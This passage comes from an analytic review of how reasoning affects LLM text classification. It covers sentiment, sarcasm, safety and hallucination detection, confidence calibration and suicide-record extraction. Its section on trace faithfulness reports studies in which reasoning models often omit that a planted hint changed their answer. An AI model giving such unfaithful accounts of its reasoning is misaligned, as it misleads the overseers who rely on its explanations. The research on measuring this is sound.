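| Kimi-K2 | 79.1 | 79.4 | 79.9 | 83.5 |
| Qwen3-Max | 82.4 | 82.5 | 84.3 | 81.4 |

On these averages, a gain of 1 to 3% is a high estimate for a single ordinary chain, which raised DeepSeek-V3.2's score by 3.6 points and changed the other four models' scores by between −1.4 and +0.3. Long reasoning gave a larger average gain of 1.9 points, but it lowered the scores of two of the five models. Most of the gain came from irony and sarcasm, where it averaged 3.8 points, compared with 0.6 on the other three datasets.

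Guo, Zhang and Qin quote many changes as a percentage of the starting score, which makes them look larger. A 4.0-point change for GPT-4o-mini on AG News becomes 4.81%, and a 35.8-point gain for Qwen3-8B on sarcasm becomes 111.89%. The long chains were limited to 2,048 tokens, against 512 for each call under the other strategies, whereas DeepSeek-R1 averages nearly 9,000 tokens on competition mathematics. The results therefore provide little evidence about what happens when a model reasons at full length.

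### A gain that mostly repairs the baseline

One of the largest improvements was on sarcasm detection, where Qwen3-8B's macro F1 rose from 31.97 with direct answers to 60.37 with long reasoning. The direct-answer score is suspiciously low. *Sarcasm Detection in a Less-Resourced Language* (2024) reports that the test set has 200 sarcastic and 1,200 non-sarcastic tweets, so a program that always answered "not sarcastic" would have a macro F1 of 46.

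Accuracy and macro F1 together are enough to work back to the approximate counts of right and wrong answers.

| Qwen3-8B on sarcasm | Accuracy | Macro F1 | Tweets called sarcastic | Of which correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 32.1% | 32.0 | about 1,150 | about 199 |
| Long reasoning | 68.2% | 60.4 | about 580 | about 166 |
| Always "not sarcastic" | 85.7% | 46.2 | 0 | 0 |

With direct answers, Qwen3-8B labeled four in five tweets sarcastic. Long reasoning removed about 540 false alarms and lost about 33 real cases. This improvement mostly comes from correcting a strong tendency to say yes, and is much weaker evidence that the model can detect sarcasm. Llama-3.1-8B, a model of the same size, scored 62.14 with direct answers, slightly above Qwen3-8B with long reasoning, but a chain of thought lowered its score to 52.21. GPT-5.2, whose direct answers were much better, gained 4.4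 points from long reasoning.

The poor baseline also affects the conclusion about model size. Long reasoning raised Qwen3-8B's average accuracy by 14 points, from 66.4% with direct answers to 80.70%. Guo, Zhang and Qin report that long reasoning does little for small models, but they cite the rise from 80.44%, the model's average when voting over several chains. In macro F1, the gain over direct answers is 12.5 points, nine tenths of which came from the two tweet datasets where the direct answers were close to useless.

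### What the extra tokens buy

*TextReasoningBench* has two measures of whether reasoning is worth its cost. Absolute efficiency divides macro F1 by the total number of tokens T used on the test set:

AE = F1 / T.

Marginal efficiency divides the improvement over direct answers by the extra tokens that it took:

ME = ( F1 − F1 of direct answers ) / ( T − T of direct answers ).

AE and ME are both very small, so the results tables multiply AE by 10⁶ and ME by 10⁸ (the definition of ME in the text uses 10³). Averaged over the five datasets, Qwen3-8B used 71,938 tokens and reached an F1 of 0.6581 when answering directly, and used 123,828 tokens and reached 0.7391 with a chain of thought. AE therefore falls from 0.6581 / 71,938 = 9.15 × 10⁻⁶ to 0.7391 / 123,828 = 5.97 × 10⁻⁶. ME is 0.0810 / 51,890 = 1.56 × 10⁻⁶, or about 6,400 extra tokens for each additional point of F1.

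| Strategy (Qwen3-8B) | Tokens | F1 | AE × 10⁶ | ME × 10⁸ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 71,938 | 0.658 | 9.15 | – |
| Chain of thought | 123,828 | 0.739 | 5.97 | 156 |
| Vote over chains | 581,748 | 0.780 | 1.34 | 24 |
| Tree of thoughts | 2,191,753 | 0.694 | 0.32 | 1.7 |

Doubling the test set halves AE, so AE scores from different datasets are not comparable. AE also rewards low compute use almost regardless of quality. On sarcasm detection, Qwen3-8B's direct answers have an AE of 8.03 and its long reasoning 1.08, although the direct answers are worse than always printing "not sarcastic". ME is closer to what a user wants to know, but it turns negative when a strategy is more accurate and uses less compute than answering directly, so readers need to check its sign against the F1.

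The token counts have problems. Kimi-K2's AE on AG News, 127.52, implies that its direct answers used about 6,650 tokens for the whole test set. That is less than one token per article for the listed 7,600 articles, so the models must have labelled far fewer; AG News is described as a subset in the results tables. The same calculation gives 28 tokens per tweet for Qwen3-8B's direct answers on sarcasm, fewer than the prompt alone would need, even though T is supposed to include the prompt. Three of GPT-5.2's strategies also show a standard deviation of exactly zero on all five datasets, which is hard to get from five random runs. The broad pattern of small gains for many more tokens does not depend on these details, but differences of a point or so between strategies are weak evidence that one is better.

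### The most talkative model on financial news

Vamvourellis and Mehta (2025), in *Reasoning or Overthinking*, tested the same question on Financial PhraseBank, a set of 4,845 sentences from financial news. Five to eight people with a background in finance had labelled each sentence positive, neutral or negative. The paper tested three OpenAI models, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and the reasoning model o3-mini, with prompts that asked for only a label, a short chain of thought, a long one, or a label followed by an explanation.

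GPT-4o agreed best with the annotators when asked for only a label. o3-mini wrote four to five times as many tokens as the other two models and scored lowest. On the sentences where all annotators agreed, GPT-4o had a macro F1 of 0.895 and o3-mini had 0.797 when both were asked for only a label.

Most of o3-mini's errors were neutral sentences that it labeled positive. It did this to 43% of the neutral sentences, compared with 20% for GPT-4o. In one example, it inferred growth from a company's presence in a few American towns, though the sentence did not mention growth. However, it correctly labeled 95% of the positive sentences, compared with 80% for GPT-4o.

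The gap between o3-mini and GPT-4o may have nothing to do with the reasoning trace, because they are different models and o3-mini reasons internally even when asked for a bare label. Vamvourellis and Mehta also found that F1 fell steadily as outputs grew longer, from 0.802 for the shortest fifth of o3-mini's outputs to 0.464 for the longest. They attribute this to overthinking, but a model probably writes more about harder sentences, and the data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

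Comparing prompts gives cleaner evidence, because the model stays the same. On sentences with full agreement, a long chain of thought lowered GPT-4o's score from 0.895 to 0.866 and GPT-4.1's from 0.890 to 0.799. But asking for the label first and the explanation afterwards also lowered the scores, to 0.865 and 0.830. An explanation written after the label cannot have influenced it, so the different wording of the prompt must account for all of GPT-4o's loss under chain of thought and perhaps two thirds of GPT-4.1's.

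### DeepSeek-R1 on sentiment

Huang and Wang (2025) report a more favourable result in *Explainable Sentiment Analysis with DeepSeek-R1*. They compared R1 with GPT-4o on three tasks, with between 0 and 50 labelled examples in the prompt. On Amazon reviews with five labels, from strongly negative to strongly positive, R1 reached an F1 of 91.39 with 30 examples, and GPT-4o peaked at 87.99 with 40. On IMDB film reviews with two labels, both reached 99.31. On GoEmotions, which has 27 emotions, R1 scored 46.02 and GPT-4o scored 45.99.

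These are the best of seven scores for each model, chosen on the test set. The Amazon test set has about 550 reviews, and R1's score on it rises from 84.70 with 20 examples to 91.39 with 30, then falls to 86.87 with 40. The tie at 99.31 on IMDB means each model got three of about 434 reviews wrong. Averaged over all seven settings, R1 still leads GPT-4o on Amazon, by 84.0 to 79.1, so its advantage is probably real. R1 was slower, taking 20 seconds per IMDB review, while GPT-4o took under three.

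This study can't show what reasoning contributed, because R1 was not built from GPT-4o. A year later, *Task Complexity Matters* (Huang and Wang, 2026), by the same two researchers, compared R1 with DeepSeek-V3, which has the same base model as R1.

| F1 | V3, no examples | R1, no examples | V3, best setting | R1, best setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IMDB (2 labels) | 97.9 | 78.0 | 99.3 | 99.3 |
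| Amazon (5 labels) | 81.6 | 78.3 | 86.6 | 91.4 |
| GoEmotions (27 labels) | 39.1 | 42.8 | 42.2 | 46.0 |

With no examples, R1 beat V3 only on the 27-emotion task. Its 20-point loss on IMDB is strange, because the study's smallest distilled model, with 8 billion parameters, scored 92.2 on the same prompt. Huang and Wang (2026) attribute such losses to traces that dwell on minor complaints in a favourable review until the predicted label changes from positive to negative. R1 could also have lost points by not returning the label in the requested form, which examples would also fix. Either way, R1 gained more than 21 points from examples, which does not fit DeepSeek's warning that worked examples consistently hurt it.

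The same study also compared seven models with thinking on and off. With no examples, thinking raised F1 on the 27 emotions for six of the seven, by 1.1 to 6.9 points for the Qwen3 models and by 16 for Mistral's Magistral, which started from a very low 22.0. On IMDB the changes were within about two points either way, and on Amazon they ranged from −10.2 to +12.2 with no clear pattern. Labelled examples often helped more than thinking. On Amazon, Qwen3-32B scored 75.7 with neither, 89.0 with examples alone and 74.9 with thinking alone.

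Huang and Wang (2026) conclude that reasoning becomes worthwhile as the number of labels grows. The emotion results support this, but three datasets give only weak evidence of a trend, and they also differ in subject, text length and source. The paper's averages over all 504 configurations are even weaker evidence. On IMDB, the non-reasoning configurations average 91.5 with a standard deviation of 20.8, although none of these models scored below 94 without examples. A few settings must have failed almost completely and lowered the average.

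### Why reasoning can lower agreement with the labels

Researchers call the general problem overthinking, which *Do LLMs Really Need 10+ Thoughts* (2025) defines as extra thought tokens that bring no gain in performance. According to the survey *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), accuracy usually rises and then falls as reasoning gets longer. The term overthinking does not explain why accuracy falls. Qwen3-8B's scores in the efficiency table above follow the same pattern, but the final drop comes with tree of thoughts, which is a different procedure from a single chain, so it does not show that one trace grew too long.

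One explanation for the loss of accuracy is that human labels reflect first impressions. Annotators of financial sentences read quickly, and most call a 1% rise in sales positive. A model that reasons about whether 1% is significant may give a defensible answer that doesn't match the label. Vamvourellis and Mehta's data fit this explanation: a long chain of thought lowered GPT-4.1's F1 by nine points on sentences where every annotator agreed, but by only two where barely half did. The explanation fits sarcasm detection less well, because the labels in iSarcasmEval come from the people who wrote the tweets, who know what they meant.

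Another explanation, that the task needs no intermediate steps and a trace can only introduce errors, may hold for film reviews but does not account for every loss. *SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can tell if a string is a palindrome. The answer can be computed without relying on an annotator's impression, and a trace should be well suited to comparing letters one by one. Yet with four examples in the prompt, Qwen3.6-27B got 95.2% right with thinking off and 88.6% with thinking on. Thinking made no difference on tasks that Gemma4-31B already did almost perfectly.

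The prompt may also lack information the model needs because its labels are vague. In one of *TextReasoningBench*'s examples, the question "Who was Abraham Lincoln?" has the reference label *human*. The model gave that label when it answered directly, but chose *description* after a chain of thought, which is sensible when the prompt names the categories without defining them. Reasoning about the text can't recover a convention the annotators followed if it isn't in the prompt, but a few labelled examples can convey it. Four examples raised Qwen3-8B's score for direct answers on AG News from 78.28 to 86.04, a larger gain than any reasoning strategy achieved without examples.

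The wording of the prompt can affect results more than reasoning does. *AraReasoner* (Hasanaath, Alansari and colleagues, 2025) tested six prompts for Arabic sentiment on a 14-billion-parameter model distilled from R1, and F1 ranged from 35.6 to 91.0. Few reported effects of reasoning are nearly that large, so a study that uses a single prompt may measure how well that prompt suits the model with and without reasoning.

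Turning thinking on lowered nearly every core measure for GLM-4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.1 on the main task of *GMP* (2026), a benchmark for moderating online content under explicit and changing rules. Reasoning might be expected to help here, since the model can check a text against each rule in turn, but the suggested cause is that long reasoning draws the model away from the literal rule. Reasoning steps did help in *SoftHateBench* (2026), which contains hostile posts that leave their conclusion unstated. Three small models caught more of these posts when the prompt supplied the missing inferences, though they might have written worse ones on their own.

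### Prompted steps, trained reasoning and newer models

Much of this evidence comes from ordinary models prompted to think step by step. Reasoning trained by RL may have different effects. In *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?*, Ni, Fan and colleagues (2025) asked models to predict how a group of annotators would divide over a text, in 60 setups across three tasks. A prompted chain of thought improved the predictions of ordinary chat models, but reasoning of the kind that RL with checkable rewards produces made predictions worse. One plausible reason is that such training always rewards a single correct answer, which prepares models poorly for texts on which people legitimately differ. The long chains in *TextReasoningBench* fall between the two kinds of reasoning, because the prompt carried the same "step by step" instruction and only the token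 limit was higher.

Results on models from 2026 mostly show that a longer chain of thought has a small effect on accuracy. *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* tested models at each reasoning effort setting their developers offer. The task was to choose the dictionary sense of a word in a sentence, a classification task with many fine distinctions. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at low effort and at each model's highest setting.

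| Model | Low effort | Highest effort | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.6 | 94.9 | +0.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 93.7 | 94.6 | +0.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 92.2 | 91.8 | −0.4 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 89.9 | 90.7 | +0.8 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 77.0 | 84.3 | +7.3 |

Raising the reasoning effort changed the scores of the three strongest models by less than a point, and Sonnet 5's score fell slightly. Only GPT-5 Nano, the smallest model, improved much, gaining 7.3 points, 6.6 of them between low and medium effort. The table compares only different amounts of reasoning, so it does not show how much the strong models would lose without any. The scores may also be near the limit that the reference labels allow, as the study's subtitle, *When the Labels Become the Bottleneck*, suggests.

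*OmniToM* (2026) tests Gemini 2.5 Flash with thinking on and off, and GPT-5 at low and medium effort, though on only 21 stories. The task is to label what the characters believe. Gemini got 92.97% of labels right without thinking and 92.92% with it, while GPT-5 got 92.00% at low effort and 92.46% at medium. The benchmark's developers kept thinking off for Gemini and effort low for GPT-5.

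## How reasoning changes a classifier's confidence, precision and recall

A model gives its label a probability, which many people use to decide which answers to act on and which to send to a human reviewer. Reasoning often makes this probability less useful, even when it makes the labels slightly more accurate.

### From a label's probability to a decision

Suppose a model must call a message safe or unsafe. Software sends it the instructions and the message, then begins the answer itself with a fragment such as `{"classification": "`. The next token should be a label, so the software reads the probabilities of the two label tokens and rescales them to sum to 1:

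s = p(unsafe) / ( p(unsafe) + p(safe) ).

When thinking is on, the model finishes its trace before the software adds the fragment, so the score s depends on both the trace and the message.

A classifier flags a message if its score s is at least a threshold τ. A model that prints its more probable label implicitly uses τ = 0.5. *Llama Guard*, a widely used safety classifier built on a language model, prints "safe" or "unsafe" as its first token, and *TWGuard* (2026) gets a score from that token's probability. Raising τ reduces false alarms but also lowers recall. To compare classifiers under a strict limit on false alarms, researchers raise τ until each model flags at most 1% of the actual negatives, then report its recall.

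Here are two invented classifiers, each tested on 1,000 unsafe and 1,000 safe messages.

| Classifier | Unsafe flagged at τ = 0.5 | Safe flagged at τ = 0.5 | Accuracy | τ that leaves 10 false alarms | Unsafe flagged at that τ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread-out scores | 780 | 220 | 78% | 0.85 | 400 |
| Extreme scores | 800 | 160 | 82% | 0.9998 | 140 |

At τ = 0.5 the second classifier has better precision, recall and accuracy. But most of its 160 false alarms and most of its correct flags score almost 1, so a threshold that removes 150 of the false alarms also removes most of the correct flags. Rescaling the scores can't fix this, because recall at a fixed FPR depends only on how the messages are ordered by score. A chat service that screens millions of harmless messages would prefer the first classifier.

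### Accuracy against recall at a 1% false positive rate

*Reasoning's Razor* (Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025), a study from Apple, tested how reasoning affects precision and recall on two yes-or-no tasks. The first was to judge whether a user's prompt or a model's response is unsafe, on nine datasets. The second was hallucination detection, on six datasets, where the model gets a question, a source text and an answer, and judges whether the source supports the answer. This task is close to "does this record state X?", since the model checks a claim against a text it is given.

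The study covered five ordinary chat models, three reasoning models and three models fine-tuned for one of the tasks. The model it calls "DeepSeek-R1" is a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model distilled from R1. To turn thinking off, the study gave the ordinary models a prompt that asked only for a label and gave the reasoning models an empty thinking block. The table gives averages in per cent, weighted by dataset size.

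| Task and model | Accuracy, off | Accuracy, on | Recall at 1% FPR, off | Recall at 1% FPR, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety: fine-tuned Llama-3-8B | 76.9 | 80.6 | 40.0 | 13.8 |
| Safety: Qwen2.5-32B | 80.5 | 81.8 | 36.1 | 24.1 |
| Safety: QwQ-32B | 80.4 | 80.6 | 31.7 | 8.1 |
| Safety: K2-Think | 81.7 | 82.4 | 39.8 | 16.1 |
| Safety: R1 distilled | 81.9 | 80.2 | 39.9 | 22.3 |
| Hallucination: fine-tuned Lynx-8B | 71.9 | 83.0 | 46.5 | 35.4 |
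| Hallucination: Qwen2.5-32B | 81.7 | 83.8 | 51.0 | 32.6 |
| Hallucination: QwQ-32B | 81.4 | 85.8 | 51.8 | 39.2 |
| Hallucination: K2-Think | 83.1 | 85.7 | 54.4 | 53.3 |
| Hallucination: R1 distilled | 81.4 | 85.0 | 51.3 | 35.0 |

Thinking lowered recall at 1% FPR in every row and in the study's nine other pairs of averages, but it raised accuracy on hallucination detection by 2 to 11 points. On safety, two of the three reasoning models gained 0.2 and 0.7 points in accuracy, and the third lost 1.7.

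At the default threshold of τ = 0.5, the fine-tuned safety model with thinking on caught 76.9% of unsafe texts but also flagged 15.3% of safe ones. With false alarms limited to 1%, it caught 13.8% of unsafe texts. The result for QwQ-32B depends on the prompt. In a second experiment, where the prompt also asked for a confidence figure, turning thinking on lowered recall from 30.6% to 16.8%, a smaller loss than in the table.

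The disadvantage of thinking shrinks as the allowed false positive rate (FPR) rises. On hallucination detection, QwQ's recall at an FPR of 3% was about the same with thinking on (62.0%) as with it off (61.6%), and at 5% it was higher with thinking on (69.1% against 65.6%). On safety, recall at 5% was still much lower with thinking on (40.2% against 59.1%). A user who can tolerate one false alarm per 20 negative examples might therefore reasonably turn thinking on for hallucination detection and off for safety.

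Na (2026), in *Do Safety Guardrails Need to Reason?*, found a similar gap with other models. At 1% FPR, a reasoning safety classifier had a recall of 10.1%, while a small model that reads the text once and outputs only a label had 44.8%. The two models also differ in architecture, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of reasoning. Na also trained one 1.2-billion-parameter Llama model on the same data with and without reasoning. The F1 scores were nearly identical, at 81.35 and 81.42, so F1 alone would not have shown a meaningful difference.

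### Why the scores move towards certainty

Chegini and colleagues looked for the cause by stopping the model after each token of its reasoning, adding the answer fragment and reading the score at that point. In one example, an ordinary Llama model prompted to reason gave a safe message a 9% probability of being unsafe at the start of its reasoning and 99% by the end. Averaged over all false alarms, the probability of the wrong label rose steadily during the reasoning, for both tasks and several models.

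Some of that rise is a selection effect. Only cases that ended above 0.5 count as false alarms, so any that started lower had to rise. But selection doesn't explain why most ended close to certainty, since a score of 0.6 would have been enough. Across all texts, the fine-tuned safety model put most scores below 0.1 or above 0.9 with thinking on, wrong answers included, whereas many fell between 0.3 and 0.7 with thinking off.

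The formula from the previous section suggests a reason. After a trace z, the score is p(y | x, z), which leaves out the chance that another trace would have led to a different label. In the zolpidem example, the model was right in 78% of runs, but the right label's score after a single trace would be either 0.95 or 0.10.

With thinking off, the ordinary 8-billion-parameter Llama model wrongly flagged 1,095 safe texts. Turning thinking on corrected 705 of these errors but added 63 new ones, leaving 453. Yet the model's accuracy on safety fell from 80.0% to 77.7%, so it must have missed more of the unsafe texts. Reasoning thus made this model less likely to flag texts. DeepSeek-R1 shows the same tendency on death records, with high precision and low recall, as the next section describes.

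Scores can become even more extreme. In *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (Na, 2026), 99.8% of the scores from a reasoning classifier for text and images were zero or one, which leaves a user almost no thresholds to choose from.

A trace does not always have this effect, and other kinds of training can also produce it. Müller, Popovič and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails*, compared base, instruction-tuned and reasoning models on multiple-choice questions. Instruction tuning alone pushed many models' label probabilities towards the extremes. Among the reasoning models, OpenAI's gpt-oss and Mistral's Magistral also gave extreme probabilities, while DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 kept theirs spread out. The researchers suggest that R1 and Qwen3 weigh several options in their traces before settling on one, but they could not test this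 because the developers had not disclosed enough about training. These results are in some tension with the Apple study, where the R1-distilled model lost nearly half its recall at 1% FPR on safety. However, the two studies used different tasks and measures. Müller and colleagues tested whether probabilities match accuracy overall, which reveals little about how a model ranks its few most confident errors.

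### An exception and three remedies

On CovidQA, a hallucination dataset of questions about COVID-19, QwQ's recall at 1% FPR was 70.6% with thinking on and 26.6% with thinking off. Chegini and colleagues attribute this to a low false positive rate of 2.4% at the default threshold. The reported percentages fit a test set of 500 supported and 500 unsupported answers, which means 12 false alarms at τ = 0.5, while a 1% limit allows five. With so few false alarms, very confident errors do little harm. K2-Think and the R1-distilled model also did far better on CovidQA with thinking on, but Lynx-8B did worse, with a recall of 57.4% with thinking on and 68.8% with it off.

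The study tested two ways to recover the lost recall, and a third way of obtaining a score.

1. **Averaging the two modes.** For each text, the researchers took the mean of the score with thinking on and the score with thinking off. On CovidQA this raised QwQ's recall to 79.2%, above either mode alone. For the five ordinary models on safety, the average gave about the same recall as thinking off, slightly higher for three models and slightly lower for two. It probably works by breaking ties: when the reasoning scores of many texts are all nearly 1, the other scores decide their order. It requires both runs, so it costs slightly more than thinking alone.
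2. **Asking for certainty.** The prompt told the model to answer "unsafe" only if it was at least 60% certain, or 90%, or another figure up to 99%. On ToxicChat, a set of real user messages, the 90% instruction raised QwQ's recall at 1% FPR with thinking on from 21.5% to 40.1%, and K2-Think's from 35.9% to 55.0%. It helped much less with thinking off, though that mode remained ahead overall.
3. **Asking for a number.** The model stated its confidence from 0 to 100, and the researchers used that figure in place of the token probability. QwQ's recall at 1% FPR was then 10.0% with thinking off and 15.5% with thinking on. This is the one comparison on safety in which thinking helped QwQ, but both figures are below those from token probabilities with the same prompt, 30.6% and 16.8%.

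Stated confidence fails at strict limits on the false positive rate (FPR) because models use so few different numbers. If a model gives its highest figure to more than 1% of the safe texts, the only way to keep the FPR at 1% or below is to flag nothing. With thinking on, QwQ's recall was zero on four of the nine safety datasets. The stated figures and the token probabilities ranked texts in broadly the same order (a rank correlation of 0.81 with thinking on, where 1 is perfect agreement), so the loss of recall comes mainly from the small number of distinct figures.

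Other researchers have tried to improve the confidence signal itself. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) found that long traces can leave the final answer's probabilities saturated in Gemini 3 Flash and a large Qwen model. For two of its datasets, it therefore cut the trace off at 95% of its length, asked for a one-token answer and read the probabilities there. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) used GRPO to reward justified confidence stated after the trace and penalise confident errors. *CALIBER* (2026) trains a model to state its confidence before reasoning, to match how often it solves the question, and again afterwards, to match whether this particular answer is right. This improved calibration on mathematics and question answering with little loss of performance. However, better calibration may not restore recall at 1% FPR if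 the model still states only a few distinct values.

### Models that return only a label

Reading a score this way requires the model's token probabilities, which some closed models do not expose. Their users get only one label per text, and so a single combination of recall and FPR, at a threshold that nobody chose. If one closed model has higher recall and a higher FPR than another, it may be the better classifier or just the more lenient one, and the labels alone are not enough to tell which. Along with recall, a study should report at least the FPR, or precision and the prevalence it depends on.

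When token probabilities are unavailable, the closest substitute for a threshold is a prompt instruction that says how certain the model must be before it gives a positive label. Each certainty level gives another pair of recall and false positive rate (FPR), but it requires another full run over the data, and the level stated in the prompt does not correspond to any known probability.

The other option is to ask the same question several times and use the share of runs that agree as the score. In Müller and colleagues' tests on scientific questions, agreement over ten runs was the only one of four measures that was well calibrated, and confidence stated in words did badly. Agreement reflects differences between traces, which a score from one trace misses. But ten runs take ten times the compute and allow only 11 possible scores, from 0/10 to 10/10. On easy labelling tasks, most texts may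 get one of the two extremes. When Na drew repeated traces from the classifier with the extreme scores, two runs on the same text disagreed only 2.5% of the time. If more than 1% of the negatives get ten wrong votes out of ten, agreement can't reach a 1% FPR either.

### Whether the trace explains the label

Users can spot confident errors by reading the trace only if the trace is faithful, meaning that it shows what actually led the model to its answer. Researchers usually test this by asking a multiple-choice question, then asking it again with a hint towards a particular answer, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is D". If the model switches to D, a second model judges whether the trace includes the hint as a reason for the switch.

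Chua and Evans (2025), in *Are DeepSeek R1 and Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?*, found that R1 admitted the professor's influence in 59% of such cases, compared with 7% for DeepSeek-V3, which is built on the same base model. R1's rate was 34% when the cue was a long argument for one option and 25% when it was a black square beside the suggested answer. When the cue was a user asking "Are you sure?", the models tested rarely, if ever, admitted the influence. Chua and Evans suggest that ordinary chat training may discourage such admissions. They used GPT-4o as a stand-in for the reward model in that training, and it usually preferred the response that didn't mention the cue.

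The rate also depends on how it is measured. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 open reasoning models on 498 questions with six kinds of hint and collected 10,276 switched answers. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the judge, the rate at which models admitted using the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. R1's rate was 74.8%, whereas an earlier study that Young tried to replicate reported 39% for R1 and 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Young's hints were more explicit, which probably explains part of the difference. A second method, which searched for keywords and sent unclear cases to a panel of three models, gave R1 a rate of 94.8% on the same answers. It also ranked Qwen3.5-27B first of the 12, compared with seventh under the Claude judge.

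Young also searched the traces and the final answers separately for acknowledgements of the hint. Keywords referring to it appeared in about 87.5% of traces but only 28.6% of answers. For OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B, the figures were 93% and 0%. An explanation given with the label is therefore a poorer guide than the trace to what influenced the label, and users see only the explanation when a model hides its trace.

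These rates measure whether a trace mentions a hint, which is narrower than faithfulness. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a trace can be faithful without mentioning the hint, and notes that a trace may mention a hint that had no effect. The tests also use artificial cues on exam questions. A nurse's note has no cue as blatant as a professor's opinion, but a heading such as "falls clinic referral" could sway a model in much the same way.

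Na tested this without cues by generating new traces for the same text and taking a majority vote. The verdict changed on only about 5% of inputs. A simple classifier fitted to the model's internal state also gave much the same confidence early in the trace as at the end, about 0.67. Na concludes that the trace mostly justifies a decision already made. The repeated traces are weak evidence for this, because sound reasoning could also reach the same verdict each time. The steady confidence is better evidence, but it seems to conflict with the Apple study's example, in which the score rose from 9% to 99%. The two findings may describe different cases, because the Apple curves cover only false alarms and Na's model had learned from traces written to support a known label.

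In extraction tasks, a user can check a label without relying on the reasoning trace. The user asks the model to quote the sentence that supports the label, then looks for that sentence in the record. The quotation may not be what led the model to its label, but a reader can see whether it states the fact.

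## Finding stated facts in clinical and public-health records

Researchers often search medical records for answers to simple questions, such as whether a scan report mentions a metastasis or whether someone had recently lost their home. People usually do this by reading the records one at a time. Several research teams have used language models instead, and some have compared reasoning models with ordinary ones.

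### Circumstances preceding a suicide

The US National Violent Death Reporting System (NVDRS) collects two reports on each violent death, one from a coroner or medical examiner and one from law enforcement. Staff called abstractors read both and code over 600 items by hand, including the circumstances that led up to the death.

In *A Multi-Stage Large Language Model Framework for Extracting Suicide-Related Social Determinants* (*Communications Medicine*, September 2025), Wang, Wei and colleagues tested whether language models could do part of this work, using NVDRS data on 267,804 suicides between 2003 and 2019. For 18 circumstances, such as an eviction, a job problem or a friend's suicide, the models had to determine whether the circumstance arose in the two weeks before the death. The researchers classed ten of these as infrequent and eight as frequent, but most of the frequent ones are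 also rare. Abstractors had coded a recent job problem in only 1.6% of the 89,115 training records.

The researchers split the question into three stages, using OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo without worked examples.

1. **Context retrieval.** The model reads the whole report with a definition of the circumstance, and lists the relevant sentences.
2. **Relevance verification.** A second model call takes each of these sentences separately and answers true or false on whether it is relevant.
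3. **Extraction.** The model reads only the remaining sentences and decides whether they mention the circumstance within the two-week window.

Annotators labelled 655 sentences from 160 notes to check the first two stages. The verification stage raised the accuracy of the selected sentences from 59.3% to 73.1%. FLAN-T5-base, a much smaller model that the researchers fine-tuned for verification, reached 86.6%. That figure is probably a little high because they chose the fine-tuned version that scored best on the same test set.

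The researchers compared the pipeline with three other methods. The first was BioBERT, a small model pre-trained on biomedical text, which they fine-tuned on the NVDRS records. The other two used GPT-3.5, one with a single prompt that asked for true or false, and the other with a chain-of-thought prompt that asked first whether the report mentioned the circumstance and then whether the circumstance fell within two weeks. The test set had 300 positive and 300 negative records per circumstance, with fewer for the three rarest, for a total of 9,860 questions.

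| Mean F1, full test set | BioBERT | GPT-3.5, single prompt | GPT-3.5, chain of thought | Three-stage pipeline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 infrequent circumstances | 0.59 | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.77 |
| 8 frequent circumstances | 0.72 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 0.76 |

BioBERT did worst on the rare circumstances, partly because it had so few training examples of them. Exposure to a disaster, for example, appeared in only 404 of the training records. A classifier trained on such data learns to answer no nearly every time, which lowers its score on a test set that is half positive. A lower threshold might have recovered some of the missed cases.

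In a small pilot, six experts coded 28 records twice. The second time, at least a day later, the sentences that the pipeline had picked out as relevant were highlighted. Their accuracy was 83.3% with the highlights and 81.5% without, and they saved about a minute per record. They had already seen the records once, so familiarity may explain some of the gain.

### DeepSeek-R1 on a tenth of the questions

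Running DeepSeek-R1 on the full test set would have taken too much compute, so Wang and colleagues tested it on a subset of 924 questions covering 16 of the 18 circumstances. Half of the questions were positive, and the number of positives per circumstance ranged from 3, for addictions such as gambling, to 43. Wang and colleagues describe R1 as trained without supervised fine-tuning, which is true only of R1-Zero.

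Counting ties, R1 had the best F1 on 7 of the 16 circumstances, the best precision on 14 and the best recall on 3. Its clearest win was on exposure to a disaster, where its F1 was 0.67 and the pipeline's was 0.31. R1 found 18 of the 35 positive records, and the pipeline found 8.

The supplementary tables give precision, recall and sample sizes for each circumstance, which is enough to work back to the counts and pool them.

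| Method, R1 subset | True positives (of 462) | False positives (of 462) | Precision | Recall | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BioBERT | 226 | 39 | 85% | 49% | 62% | 70% |
| GPT-3.5, chain of thought | 294 | 98 | 75% | 64% | 69% | 71% |
| Three-stage pipeline | 333 | 187 | 64% | 72% | 68% | 66% |
| GPT-3.5, single prompt | 383 | 203 | 65% | 83% | 73% | 69% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 308 | 18 | 94% | 67% | 78% | 81% |

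R1 has the best pooled F1 and accuracy, a stronger result than its 7 wins out of 16. The pooled counts also weaken the study's conclusion that the pipeline is the better choice when coverage matters. The pipeline found more positives than R1, but GPT-3.5 with a single prompt found even more, with slightly better precision.

That is odd, because the pipeline beat the single prompt on the full test set. The two sets of published scores are not directly comparable, because the subset scores cover only the "yes" class, while the full-set scores appear to be averages over "yes" and "no". Some of the full-set F1 values are lower than both the precision and the recall, which can't happen with a single class. However, averaged recall equals accuracy on a balanced test set, so accuracy can be compared. With the circumstances weighted as in the subset, the pipeline's accuracy was 77% on the full set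 and 66% on the subset, while the accuracy of the other three methods differed by no more than four points between the two sets. An 11-point drop over 924 questions is too large to be plausibly due to chance, so the subset or the way the pipeline ran on it must have been different. R1's 15-point lead over the pipeline is therefore probably an overestimate.

### Strict wording or better judgement

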